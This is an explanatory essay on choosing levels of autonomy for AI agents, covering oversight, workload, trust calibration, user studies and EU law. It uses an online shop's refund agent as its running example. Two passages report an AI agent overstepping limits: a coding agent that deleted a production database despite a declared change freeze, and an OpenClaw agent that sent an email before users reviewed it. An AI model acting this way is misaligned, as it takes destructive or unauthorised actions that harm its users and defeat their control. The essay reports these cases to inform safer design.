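# How much autonomy to give an AI agent: efficiency, trust and where full automation is appropriate

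## What autonomy, workload, transparency and trust mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. A chatbot can draft an email for someone to send, while an agent can send it itself. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found that researchers don't agree on a much more precise definition. Under any definition, somebody has to decide how much the agent may do before a person gets a say. That question predates AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

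A customer writes to an online shop that a lamp arrived cracked, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. The shop could handle this request at any of five levels of autonomy.

1. No AI. An employee reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, decides, and issues the payment.
2. AI suggests. The agent reads the message, notes that the order falls inside the returns window and recommends a refund. The employee still decides, and still issues the payment by hand.
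3. AI acts after approval. The agent fills in the refund and writes the reply to the customer. Neither goes out until the employee agrees.
4. AI acts subject to veto. The agent refunds the customer by default. The employee can see refunds going through and may stop or reverse one.
5. Full automation. The agent decides and pays. Nobody approves the refund or watches for a chance to veto it, though an auditor may look through a sample at the end of the month.

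The scale, from the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris, orders the levels by who decides and who acts. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) adapted it to classify what 448 developers at Microsoft would and wouldn't hand over to AI.

Choudhuri and colleagues single out two of the steps. They call the move from level 2 to level 3 the action boundary, because there the agent goes from advising to doing. At level 2 the employee has to type in the amount and the order number herself, and typing them makes her look at them. At level 3 she clicks. The move from level 3 to level 4 is the decision-making boundary, where her sign-off goes from required to optional. An easy way to tell those two levels apart is to ask what happens when she goes to lunch. At level 3 the refunds pile up and customers wait. At level 4 the money goes out. (A system whose "approve" button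 presses itself after ten minutes is therefore at level 4, whatever label the button carries.)

### Four stages inside one task

Handling a refund involves several kinds of work, which a single level of autonomy for the whole task obscures. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

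In the shop, the agent might fetch the order, the delivery record and the customer's past returns, compare them with the policy and estimate the odds of fraud, all without human involvement. It then recommends a refund, a replacement or a refusal, but an employee makes the choice and the software carries it out. That system is highly automated at every stage except the decision. In another shop, a warehouse worker might unpack the returned lamp and type in its condition, after which the software handles the rest of the return, including the decision, without asking anyone.

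Choudhuri and colleagues considered the four-stage model but chose a single scale, which gives one level per task and lets them compare very different tasks. This suits a survey, but the stages matter more to someone supervising an agent, because approval covers only the decision. The employee who approves a refund at level 3 relies on an order history that the agent fetched. If the agent fetched another customer's order, she may approve a decision that is reasonable for that order but wrong for the customer she is handling.

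Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging any such arrangement first by how it affects the performance of the people in it, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions are. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work as well as removing some of it, and can give them new things to coordinate.

### Autonomy, capability and tools

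An agent's autonomy is the degree to which it works without a person's involvement. People often confuse this with how good the agent is at the task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose an agent's autonomy and can give the same agent different levels of it. A brilliant agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a mediocre one left alone with a simple, well-defined job.

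Autonomy also doesn't depend on how many tools the agent has. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. It is highly autonomous even though it can do very few kinds of task. An agent with many tools would have low autonomy if it regularly stopped to ask its user for feedback.

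Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate reach on a separate five-level scale. At the lowest level, the agent reasons only over text it is given. At the middle level it can read outside sources but change nothing, and at the highest it can make payments or file final submissions. They describe an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Nobody approves its work, but it can't alter any official record, so the worst it can do directly is write a bad briefing. They compare it with a system that can update those records but acts only when a person triggers each step.

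They also point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself. For example, a bank transfer is just as hard to reverse when an employee has approved it.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy and its reach as things a designer can set independently. Safin and Balta agree in principle but doubt that this holds in deployment. An agent that works with less human correction has to get more right by itself, so they would limit its reach by giving it fewer powerful tools as its autonomy rises. Their curves for this relationship are illustrative and not based on measurements, but the reasoning applies to any agent that makes mistakes, which includes every agent so far.

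Feng and colleagues have an autonomy scale too, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts and Safin and Balta adapt, so anyone reading about agents is likely to meet it. It names the role the user plays. To illustrate it they keep the model, the tools and the request fixed (the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the design:

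- As an operator, the user plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions about direction and preferences, but the agent leads and the user may have no way to take over.
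- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The level numbers on the user-role scale don't match those on the Endsley and Kiris scale. A level 4 agent on the Endsley and Kiris scale acts unless someone vetoes it, whereas one on the user-role scale stops for approval before certain actions and does everything else without asking. If a supplier promises that its agent "runs at level 4", the buyer needs to know which scale the supplier means. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses four terms for the same purpose, and these match the Endsley and Kiris scale much better. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, the terms are human support, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop,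 which correspond to suggestion, approval, veto and full automation.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outsider could check an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks alone, then adding a little more human help each round until it reaches a chosen score. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This would be useful to know, but it seems closer to how much autonomy the agent could handle than to how much its designers gave it. The test therefore depends on capability, which Feng and colleagues had separated from autonomy.

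### Workload and transparency

Workload is the time and mental effort a task takes from people, including the effort of checking the agent. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 paper on how people cope when automation fails and they have to take over, describes workload as varying with the task's demands and the operator's capacity to meet them. Approving fifty refunds before noon might be easy for someone who knows the returns policy by heart but hard for a new hire.

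Workload should include the time spent checking the agent's work, because checking can use up the time the agent saves. If an employee must open the order, look at the photo and reread the policy to judge a refund the agent has prepared, she has done most of the original job and the agent has only saved her some typing.

Transparency is how well a person can see what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. This version of the idea goes back to *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, describes the report's three-level model. The lowest level covers the agent's current state, goals and progress. The middle level covers its reasoning and limitations. The highest covers what is likely to happen, including the chance of failure judged from the agent's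 past performance. On the employee's screen, the three levels might read "refunding the lamp, $60", then "photo shows a crack; order is nine days old; policy allows thirty", then "staff reversed 4 of the last 100 refunds like this one".

In this model, transparency is a property of the interface, so the same agent can be transparent to an engineer who reads its logs and opaque to an employee who sees only a green tick. Transparency seems to help. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that in simulation experiments, people performed better as the agents working with them became more transparent. They also found the more transparent agents more trustworthy, which is a benefit only if those agents deserved the trust.

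### Trust, and trust that fits

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and its bearing on machines, provides the standard definition of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. For the shop, trust means the employee's willingness to rely on the agent with the shop's money.

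Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point to the opposite case, in which people have little trust in a system but have to rely on it. An employee whose manager expects three hundred approvals a day may be in that position. A questionnaire asking whether she trusts the agent won't reveal how she treats its refunds.

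Trust also differs from the agent's reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, treats trust as the user's state of mind and trustworthiness as the system's competence and reliability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability on the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

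Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an update doubles the agent's errors and the employee's confidence barely changes, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. An agent might read order dates almost perfectly but be very bad at telling a cracked lamp from a shadow in a photo, so a single level of trust in the agent would be wrong for both tasks.

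These concepts are harder to measure than to define. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy the system is and recording how much people rely on it. Raees and Papangelis want to know whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which a simple count of agreement can miss. If an agent gets 98 of 100 refunds right and an employee approves all 100, her results look excellent and her reliance seems well matched to the agent's quality, but she has only complied with it, and both bad refunds went through. Raees and Papangelis found just 22 studies that measured this ability objectively, and 20 of those used novices, so the evidence on experienced staff is thin.

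### The trade-off as a claim to test

The more an agent does without asking, the less time and effort people spend on its work. But they also see less of what it does, so they have less evidence to base their trust on and fewer chances to stop a mistake.

Either sentence could be false for a given task. Workload may hardly fall if problems come back later as complaints. Oversight may be no weaker if the employee at level 3 was approving everything anyway. Feng and colleagues also point out that involving users in material too complex for them to follow can add errors that the agent alone would have avoided. For earlier kinds of automation, however, the claim has support. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as automation took on more, workload fell and routine performance improved,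 but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when they had to take over.

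## What greater autonomy saves and what it costs

The experiments in that meta-analysis predate today's AI agents, and many used simulated control rooms or aircraft. Researchers at the University of Patras in Greece tested the trade-off in a study of 72 people using a chat assistant in an online shop, which is closer to the refund example (*When Interfaces "Act for You"*, 2026).

### The Patras shopping experiment

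Each participant did three short shopping tasks in a mock store. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended a product, shipping option or coupon, and the participant did all the clicking. In others, the assistant filled the cart, applied any coupon, chose the shipping and went to the review page, and the participant could undo or change what it had done. These conditions correspond to levels 2 (AI suggests) and 4 (AI acts subject to veto) on the five-level scale. The researchers didn't test level 3, approval.

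The researchers also varied what the assistant told people. Half the participants got messages that stated only the recommendation or action. The other half also got a preview of the steps and a brief reason, such as the product's price or rating. Every participant used both the recommending and the acting assistant, but saw only one style of message. Software logged the time and any overrides, an eye tracker recorded where people looked, and participants rated their trust, control and unease after each task.

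| Average per task | Minimal messages, assistant recommends | Minimal messages, assistant acts | Preview and reasons, assistant recommends | Preview and reasons, assistant acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 177 | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Perceived control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Tasks with an override | 33.3% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
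| Gaze switches between chat and controls | 7.1 | 13.1 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

After adjusting for the task and the order of the conditions, the researchers found that acting saved about 26 seconds on tasks of about 180. For people who got minimal messages, it also lowered trust by 0.35 points and perceived control by 0.61, and raised unease by 0.75. The odds of an override roughly tripled. (Odds compare the tasks people overrode with the tasks they left alone, so the share of tasks with an override rose by less than that, from a third to a little over a half.)

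Those losses of trust and control occurred only with minimal messages. The statistical model's interaction term measures how much the effect of acting changed when people also got previews and reasons. For trust, it was +0.96, which added to the original −0.35 gives about +0.6, so these participants trusted the assistant more when it acted than when it only recommended. For control, −0.61 plus 0.72 leaves almost no difference. Acting raised unease by nearly the same amount with or without previews and reasons.

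Overrides also rose in both groups, by 24 percentage points each. Previews and reasons improved people's opinion of the assistant, but the experiment found no sign that they made people correct it less. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction on overrides runs from about a third to about three times the odds, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

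It's also unclear whether fewer overrides would be good. A person might override the assistant to fix a mistake or because she prefers faster shipping, and the researchers didn't separate these reasons. They also didn't vary how reliable the assistant was, so the results don't show whether the extra trust matched the assistant's reliability.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a user study in which participants judged whether an agent's output was correct, and the researchers knew the answer. A more helpful interface made checking slightly faster but barely improved participants' ability to tell right from wrong (by 0.18 standard deviations). Their confidence rose by 0.56 standard deviations, and the rise was largest (0.85) when they marked a wrong output as right.

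The Patras ratings are also inconsistent with their stated scale. The researchers describe a scale from 1 to 5 but report means of 5.18 for perceived transparency in the group with previews and reasons, and 5.12 for trust when the assistant acted in that group. Either the paper misdescribes the scale or something went wrong with the scores. The trust score also makes acting look better than recommending, so that reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The times and overrides come from software logs and don't depend on the scale.

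The experiment also covers only short tasks with low stakes. Each took two to four minutes, nobody paid for anything, and participants could undo the assistant's choices. Because the same people used both versions in a balanced order, the design is well suited to measuring the immediate effect of moving from recommending to acting. But it doesn't measure how people would behave after a month, when their trust may have grown, as it does among users of deployed coding agents.

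### Why a helpful system can make failures worse

The longer-term problem is an old one in industrial automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the system and take over when it fails. Automation can make the difficult parts of the operator's job harder by taking away the easy ones.

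Suppose the online shop lets its agent issue refunds at level 4. On an ordinary day the agent applies the returns policy quickly and consistently, so customers get their money sooner. The employee spends the time she saves on other work, which is probably why the shop bought the agent. But she now looks at fewer refunds and no longer works through each order to reach a decision, so it is harder for her to keep track of what is going on.

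If months pass without a serious fault, the employee has even less reason to look. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Requiring her to keep a log might not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her skills fade too, since people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it.

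Then a courier changes the format of its delivery records, and the agent starts refunding parcels that arrived intact. The employee has to notice the problem, find the cause and clear the queue by hand. She is out of practice and doesn't know what the week's cases looked like before the fault. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

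Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. She also argued that practice won't help operators verify the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They can't check in real time that each decision is right, and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by earlier studies. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues measured the pattern by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and how well things went, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 would mean that more automation always came with a better outcome, and −1 that it always came with a worse one.

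The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over, and −0.29 for awareness of the situation. The average for workload was −0.24, a weaker benefit than one might expect. Of the 12 experiments that asked people about their workload, six found that it fell with more automation, four found no relationship and two found that it rose.

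The trade-off was steepest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over, although not all six tested a takeover. In the shop, "the photo shows a crack and the order is nine days old" is analysis, while "refund this order" selects an action. An agent that recommends refunds has therefore crossed the line at level 2, even though the employee still issues every payment. Both versions of the Patras assistant had crossed it too.

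These averages come from rankings, so they show an effect's direction and consistency but not its size. Most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether the pattern held for experts doing realistic work, using operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report no such trade-off in the operators' performance or awareness, and conclude that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

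Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure. (The lumberjack effect is their name for the trade-off, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.) A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the system that helped the operators kept working. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings fit the trade-off. They were defending their own result, but their point about the valve seems right. A working assistant should help people deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the assistant itself fails. They accept that the question remains open for complex work outside the laboratory.

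According to human-factors slides from NASA, transparency can reduce the problems caused by failures because it supports awareness. The Patras eye-tracking data offer limited support for this. Participants who got previews and reasons looked at the changed cart or controls about 0.52 seconds after the assistant acted, on average, compared with 0.85 seconds for those who got minimal messages. But the assistant never broke down, so the data don't show whether transparency helps people recover from a failure.

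### How the work moves from doing to checking

When the Patras assistant acted, people clicked less but checked more. Those with minimal messages switched their gaze between the chat and the shopping controls nearly twice as often, 13.1 times per task compared with 7.1, even though the tasks were shorter. The researchers treat these switches as a sign that people were comparing what the assistant told them with what it had done. The 26 seconds saved already accounts for this checking, because each task was timed to its end.

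A company's own estimate of the time an agent saves may leave out the time employees spend on the agent, which is harder to count than the time they no longer spend on tasks such as issuing refunds. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on reduced supervision, describes the work involved. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide what it may do and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for someone to spot a problem and step in. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair any damage, and a customer who disputes a decision needs a way to challenge it.

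Checking an agent's work only at the end can also be harder than checking it along the way. A short summary may cover dozens of steps and obscure the one that mattered. If the agent also wrote the summary, the explanation and the statement of confidence, the employee is checking the agent's work against the agent's own account.

The net saving per task is easy to write down:

*time saved = time by hand − time spent instructing and checking − (chance of a repair × time per repair)*

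Suppose, as an invented example, that a refund takes five minutes by hand. With the agent, the employee spends two minutes checking each refund, and one in twenty needs a 15-minute repair, which averages 45 seconds per refund. The shop saves two and a quarter minutes per refund, less than half of the five it might have expected. If she needs four minutes to check each refund properly, the saving falls to 15 seconds. A small change in checking time can therefore determine whether an agent saves any time.

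In some real systems, supervising the automation has taken at least as much effort as the automation saved. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Results for partially automated cars are mixed, but some studies found that supervising the car was about as demanding as driving it (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

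A trial in the first week could underestimate what an agent will save. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 human-factors papers for their implications for office work. They report that working with automation can at first take more mental effort than working without it, and that this extra effort shrinks as people learn. An early trial could also miss problems that appear later. Vu and colleagues note that software for automating office routines has tended to bring quick benefits followed by difficult maintenance, partly because organisations lose their knowledge of how the process works.

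Randomised trials avoid some of these accounting problems by timing the whole job with and without AI. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers three design tasks, with or without a tool that turns written prompts into prototypes. Among people who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time, and product managers gained more than designers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. Comparing only people who finished could also bias the result, because the tool may have affected who finished.

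An earlier trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that experienced developers took about 20% longer on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI use. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but the method is still useful. METR recorded developers' screens and sorted their time into 27 kinds of activity, which makes it possible to see where any saved time went.

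Neither trial was designed to measure how well people could stop an agent's mistakes. The Patras experiment measured both time and intervention, but included no planted mistakes for people to catch. A company would need to record total time and caught errors in the same trial to learn how greater autonomy affects its own work.

A saving can be misleading without the second number, because people can also save time by not checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing ahead of understanding how the agent had produced its output. Some watched only for surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished or the application ran. They often chose to do this deliberately for low-stakes work, so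 it wasn't always automation bias (accepting automated output without enough checking). But people could also become less careful without noticing at the time.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, manage files and send messages from a person's own computer. These users describe a similar trade-off. When they let the agent run autonomously, they reported saving time rather than getting better results. What they gained varied with what they valued, but supervision was a burden in every group. Posts like these can show what users notice about an agent, but not how often it saves time overall, because people choose what to post.

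### Regret, and what people will trade for control

Autonomy has some drawbacks besides lost time and errors. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw. The agent found a tuition deadline in a folder, emailed a professor, compared internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. Students rated each task on several five-point scales.

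Students trusted the agent least on the email task, where trust averaged 3.10, against 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting was also strongest there, averaging 4.65, against 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them first. One acknowledged telling it to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the draft. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that a user accepts the work as competent but regrets that the agent went ahead without authorisation. A milder version appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

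The evidence that students felt regret and not only disappointment is weaker than it first looks. They rated the email the least successful task, at 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30, so doubts about quality may explain part of the lost trust. The researchers inferred regret from written comments rather than measuring it. Although 18 of the 20 students wanted a preview, no comparison group saw one, so the study can't show that a preview would have prevented the regret.

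The study's design is better suited to showing that the same person wants different amounts of autonomy from the same agent from task to task. Checking an assignment before submission had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but students were fairly relaxed about it, perhaps because the agent only identified a file and they submitted it themselves. The email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that this combination caused the students' reaction to the email, but say they can't tell which part mattered more.

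People may also give up control willingly if they get enough in return. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make a decision for them. The descriptions varied in whether the participant kept the final say and in how good the outcome would be. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the samples reported in the paper add up to 631.

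In one experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through an algorithm or an expert, each offering an expected return of either 3% or 21%. The algorithm's return explained about 26% of the variation in their preferences, and the expert's return explained another 20%. Whether people had the final say explained 1% or 2% for each. When another 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, the return still mattered a great deal, but having the final say had no reliable effect.

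The results were different for dating. Another 210 people imagined that an algorithm or an expert would choose a date for them, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Control explained 13% to 15% of the variation for both the algorithm and the expert, more than accuracy did (8% to 10%). How much people value control apparently varies, and they may care about it more when the decision is personal or success is harder to define.

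The investment results are easy to overread, because seven times the return is a very generous offer and participants gave up control of only £1, which the researchers had provided. Random assignment allows Schaap and colleagues to show that the promised outcomes and the offer of control changed people's preferences, but preferences are a separate matter from oversight. Someone may feel uneasy when an assistant acts for her, as people did in Patras, and still choose it because it promises a better result. She then depends on that promise being accurate. Everyone who went ahead with the £1 investment received the full 21%, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the promise is inaccurate.

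## Sorting tasks by the cost of an error, reversibility and the law

The students who used OpenClaw minded an unreviewed email far more than an unreviewed file search, although the same agent did both. Most jobs similarly mix tasks that nobody needs to watch with tasks that could do lasting damage, so it is easier to choose a level of autonomy for each task than for the whole job.

### Splitting a job and grading its parts

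In the online shop, handling returns includes reading the customer's message, finding the order, judging the photo, choosing a refund or a replacement, paying, and writing back. A sensible way to divide the job is by the consequences of a mistake. An employee pays a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund with the same button, but they should count as separate tasks if the owner would barely notice losing the smaller sum.

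Somebody who knows the work can then grade each task by asking:

- What does one error cost, and who bears that cost?
- Can anyone undo the action, at what price, and before harm follows?
- How soon would an error show?
- How many cases does the agent handle?
- How long does a proper review take, and how long can the case wait for one?
- Who answers for the result?

Adding the grades into one score would hide how they affect each other. For example, a payment that the shop can recall for 30 days is irreversible in practice if the shop finds errors only in its quarterly accounts. The answer to the last question should be a person's name. If nobody is willing to give their name, the other grades are probably too generous.

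A mid-sized shop might grade three tasks as follows. The grades are invented, and "production database" means the live database that holds customers' orders.

| | Meeting reminders | Customer refunds | Change to the production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | A few wasted minutes, or a missed meeting | About $60, or an angry customer | Possibly every customer's order |
| Reversibility | Nobody can unsend one, but a correction usually works | Partial: the shop can ask for the money back | Depends on whether staff have tested restoring a backup |
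| How soon an error shows | Within hours | Days for a wrong refusal, perhaps never for a wrong payment | Seconds for a crash, months for quietly corrupted records |
| Volume | Hundreds a day | Hundreds a day | A few a week |
| Time for review | Review would take longer than the task | A few minutes each, and most can wait until the afternoon | An hour or more, and most changes can wait a day |
| Who answers | Office manager | Head of customer service | Engineer responsible for the database |
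| Highest level to consider | 5, full automation | 4, veto, for small sums; 3, approval, for large ones | 3, approval |

Customers will complain when an agent wrongly denies them a refund, but probably not when it grants one they weren't owed. A manager who counts complaints will therefore see only the wrongful denials, and an agent that refunds everyone will look very good.

The grade for a database task depends mostly on whether the data is backed up. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live production database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A snapshot saved the data. The company that ran the platform then separated development from production data, improved its rollback, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't act. In Ghanem's reading, reversibility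 mattered more than the instruction not to make changes.

### Repetitive work and low-risk work

How often a task recurs doesn't determine how much harm a mistake in it can do. People tend to give an agent their repetitive work first, partly because it is dull and partly because it looks safe. Payroll is repetitive, but a mistake in it can leave hundreds of people unable to pay their rent, whereas choosing the music for the annual party is rare and harmless.

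Repetition can also turn a cheap error into an expensive one:

*damage before discovery = cases per day × share affected × days until someone notices × cost per error*

Suppose the shop's agent handles 500 refund requests a day, and a courier's new record format makes it wrongly approve 5% of them, at $60 each. That is 25 bad refunds a day, or $1,500. If someone notices by the evening, the shop loses only that day's $1,500. If the problem shows up only in the accounts after 90 days, the shop has lost $135,000 on 2,250 bad refunds, even though each error is still only $60.

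An agent is more likely than an employee to make the same mistake whenever the same condition comes up. A tired employee's mistakes vary from day to day, and her colleagues make different ones. Ghanem similarly argues that when organisations all rely on one model, errors that would once have been scattered become systemic.

High volume also makes it easier to measure how often the agent is wrong. Five hundred cases a day give the shop plenty of data, whereas a database change that happens twice a year gives it almost none. The shop can also reduce the terms of the formula directly. A cap on the day's total refunds limits the damage even if nobody notices the error, and a daily comparison with the courier's records shortens the delay in noticing it.

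### When a higher level is justified

Ghanem lists circumstances that justify higher autonomy: the action is reversible, a check independent of the agent exists and someone has measured it, the decision can't wait for a competent person to review it, there are so many decisions that reviewers would just rubber-stamp them, or delay would help an attacker. Few tasks have all of these features, so the paper also gives a rule for combining them.

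The rule allows full automation only when the action can be undone automatically and quickly, an error would do little harm, a strong independent check exists, and hostile outsiders can't influence what the agent sees. Removing duplicate security alerts meets these conditions. When an error would do serious harm or the action is hard to undo, the agent may act only with a person's approval, provided there is time for an informed review. The agent is limited to giving advice when no good independent check exists and either the stakes are high or an outsider could manipulate the inputs. People always make some decisions themselves, including whether to change the agent's own limits or switch off a safety control.

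A second AI system may not meet the requirement for an independent check, because a checker built on the same model as the refund agent may misread the same photos. Suppose the agent is wrong in 4% of cases, and the checker misses 10% of the errors that staff plant as a test. If the two systems failed independently, 0.4% of all refunds would be wrong and undetected (4% × 10%). Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker is independent of the agent. If the checker misses 30% of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 3, and 1.2% of all refunds are wrong and undetected.

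Buying the checker from another company may help less than expected, because AI companies train their models on overlapping public data. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment in which a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have produced. An ordinary rule, such as "never refund more than the customer paid", doesn't share the model's blind spots. But it catches only what somebody thought to write down, and it doesn't test whether the returns policy is a good one.

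Refunds show why it is worth adding a question about exposure to hostile outsiders to the six grading questions. Customers can fake a photo of a cracked lamp. If the shop can't check the photo independently, Ghanem's rule would keep the agent at advising, two levels below the veto in the table. But the shop can check a claim that a parcel never arrived against the courier's record, which the customer can't edit. That looks like a good reason to split refunds again, by the kind of evidence behind the claim.

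The rule is flawed, however, because it permits the veto level for any action that meets all but one of the conditions for full automation, even if the missing condition is reversibility. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion and describes the veto level as one for reversible actions. A veto is of little use if the employee sees an irreversible action only after it has happened. It seems safer to require reversibility for the veto level, no matter how well an action meets the other conditions.

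Ghanem also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as a low or high cost, and reports no new experiment. Ghanem hypothesises that at high volume, auditing a sample of an agent's work would catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Ghanem says the hypothesis would be refuted if reviewers approving every action kept catching the same share of errors as the volume rose.

### Decisions the law reserves for people

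The law may prohibit an agent from doing a task alone even when any errors would be minor and reversible. The two most important EU laws here are the AI Act, which regulates systems according to their purpose, and the GDPR, the data protection law, whose limits depend on how a decision affects a person.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also requires developers to supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias.

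Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a veto might be enough for some systems. Full automation is much harder to reconcile with the article, because nobody would be watching and able to step in. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

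The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in a list of sensitive fields, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the sensitive fields, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while the refund agent probably wouldn't. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

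Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.

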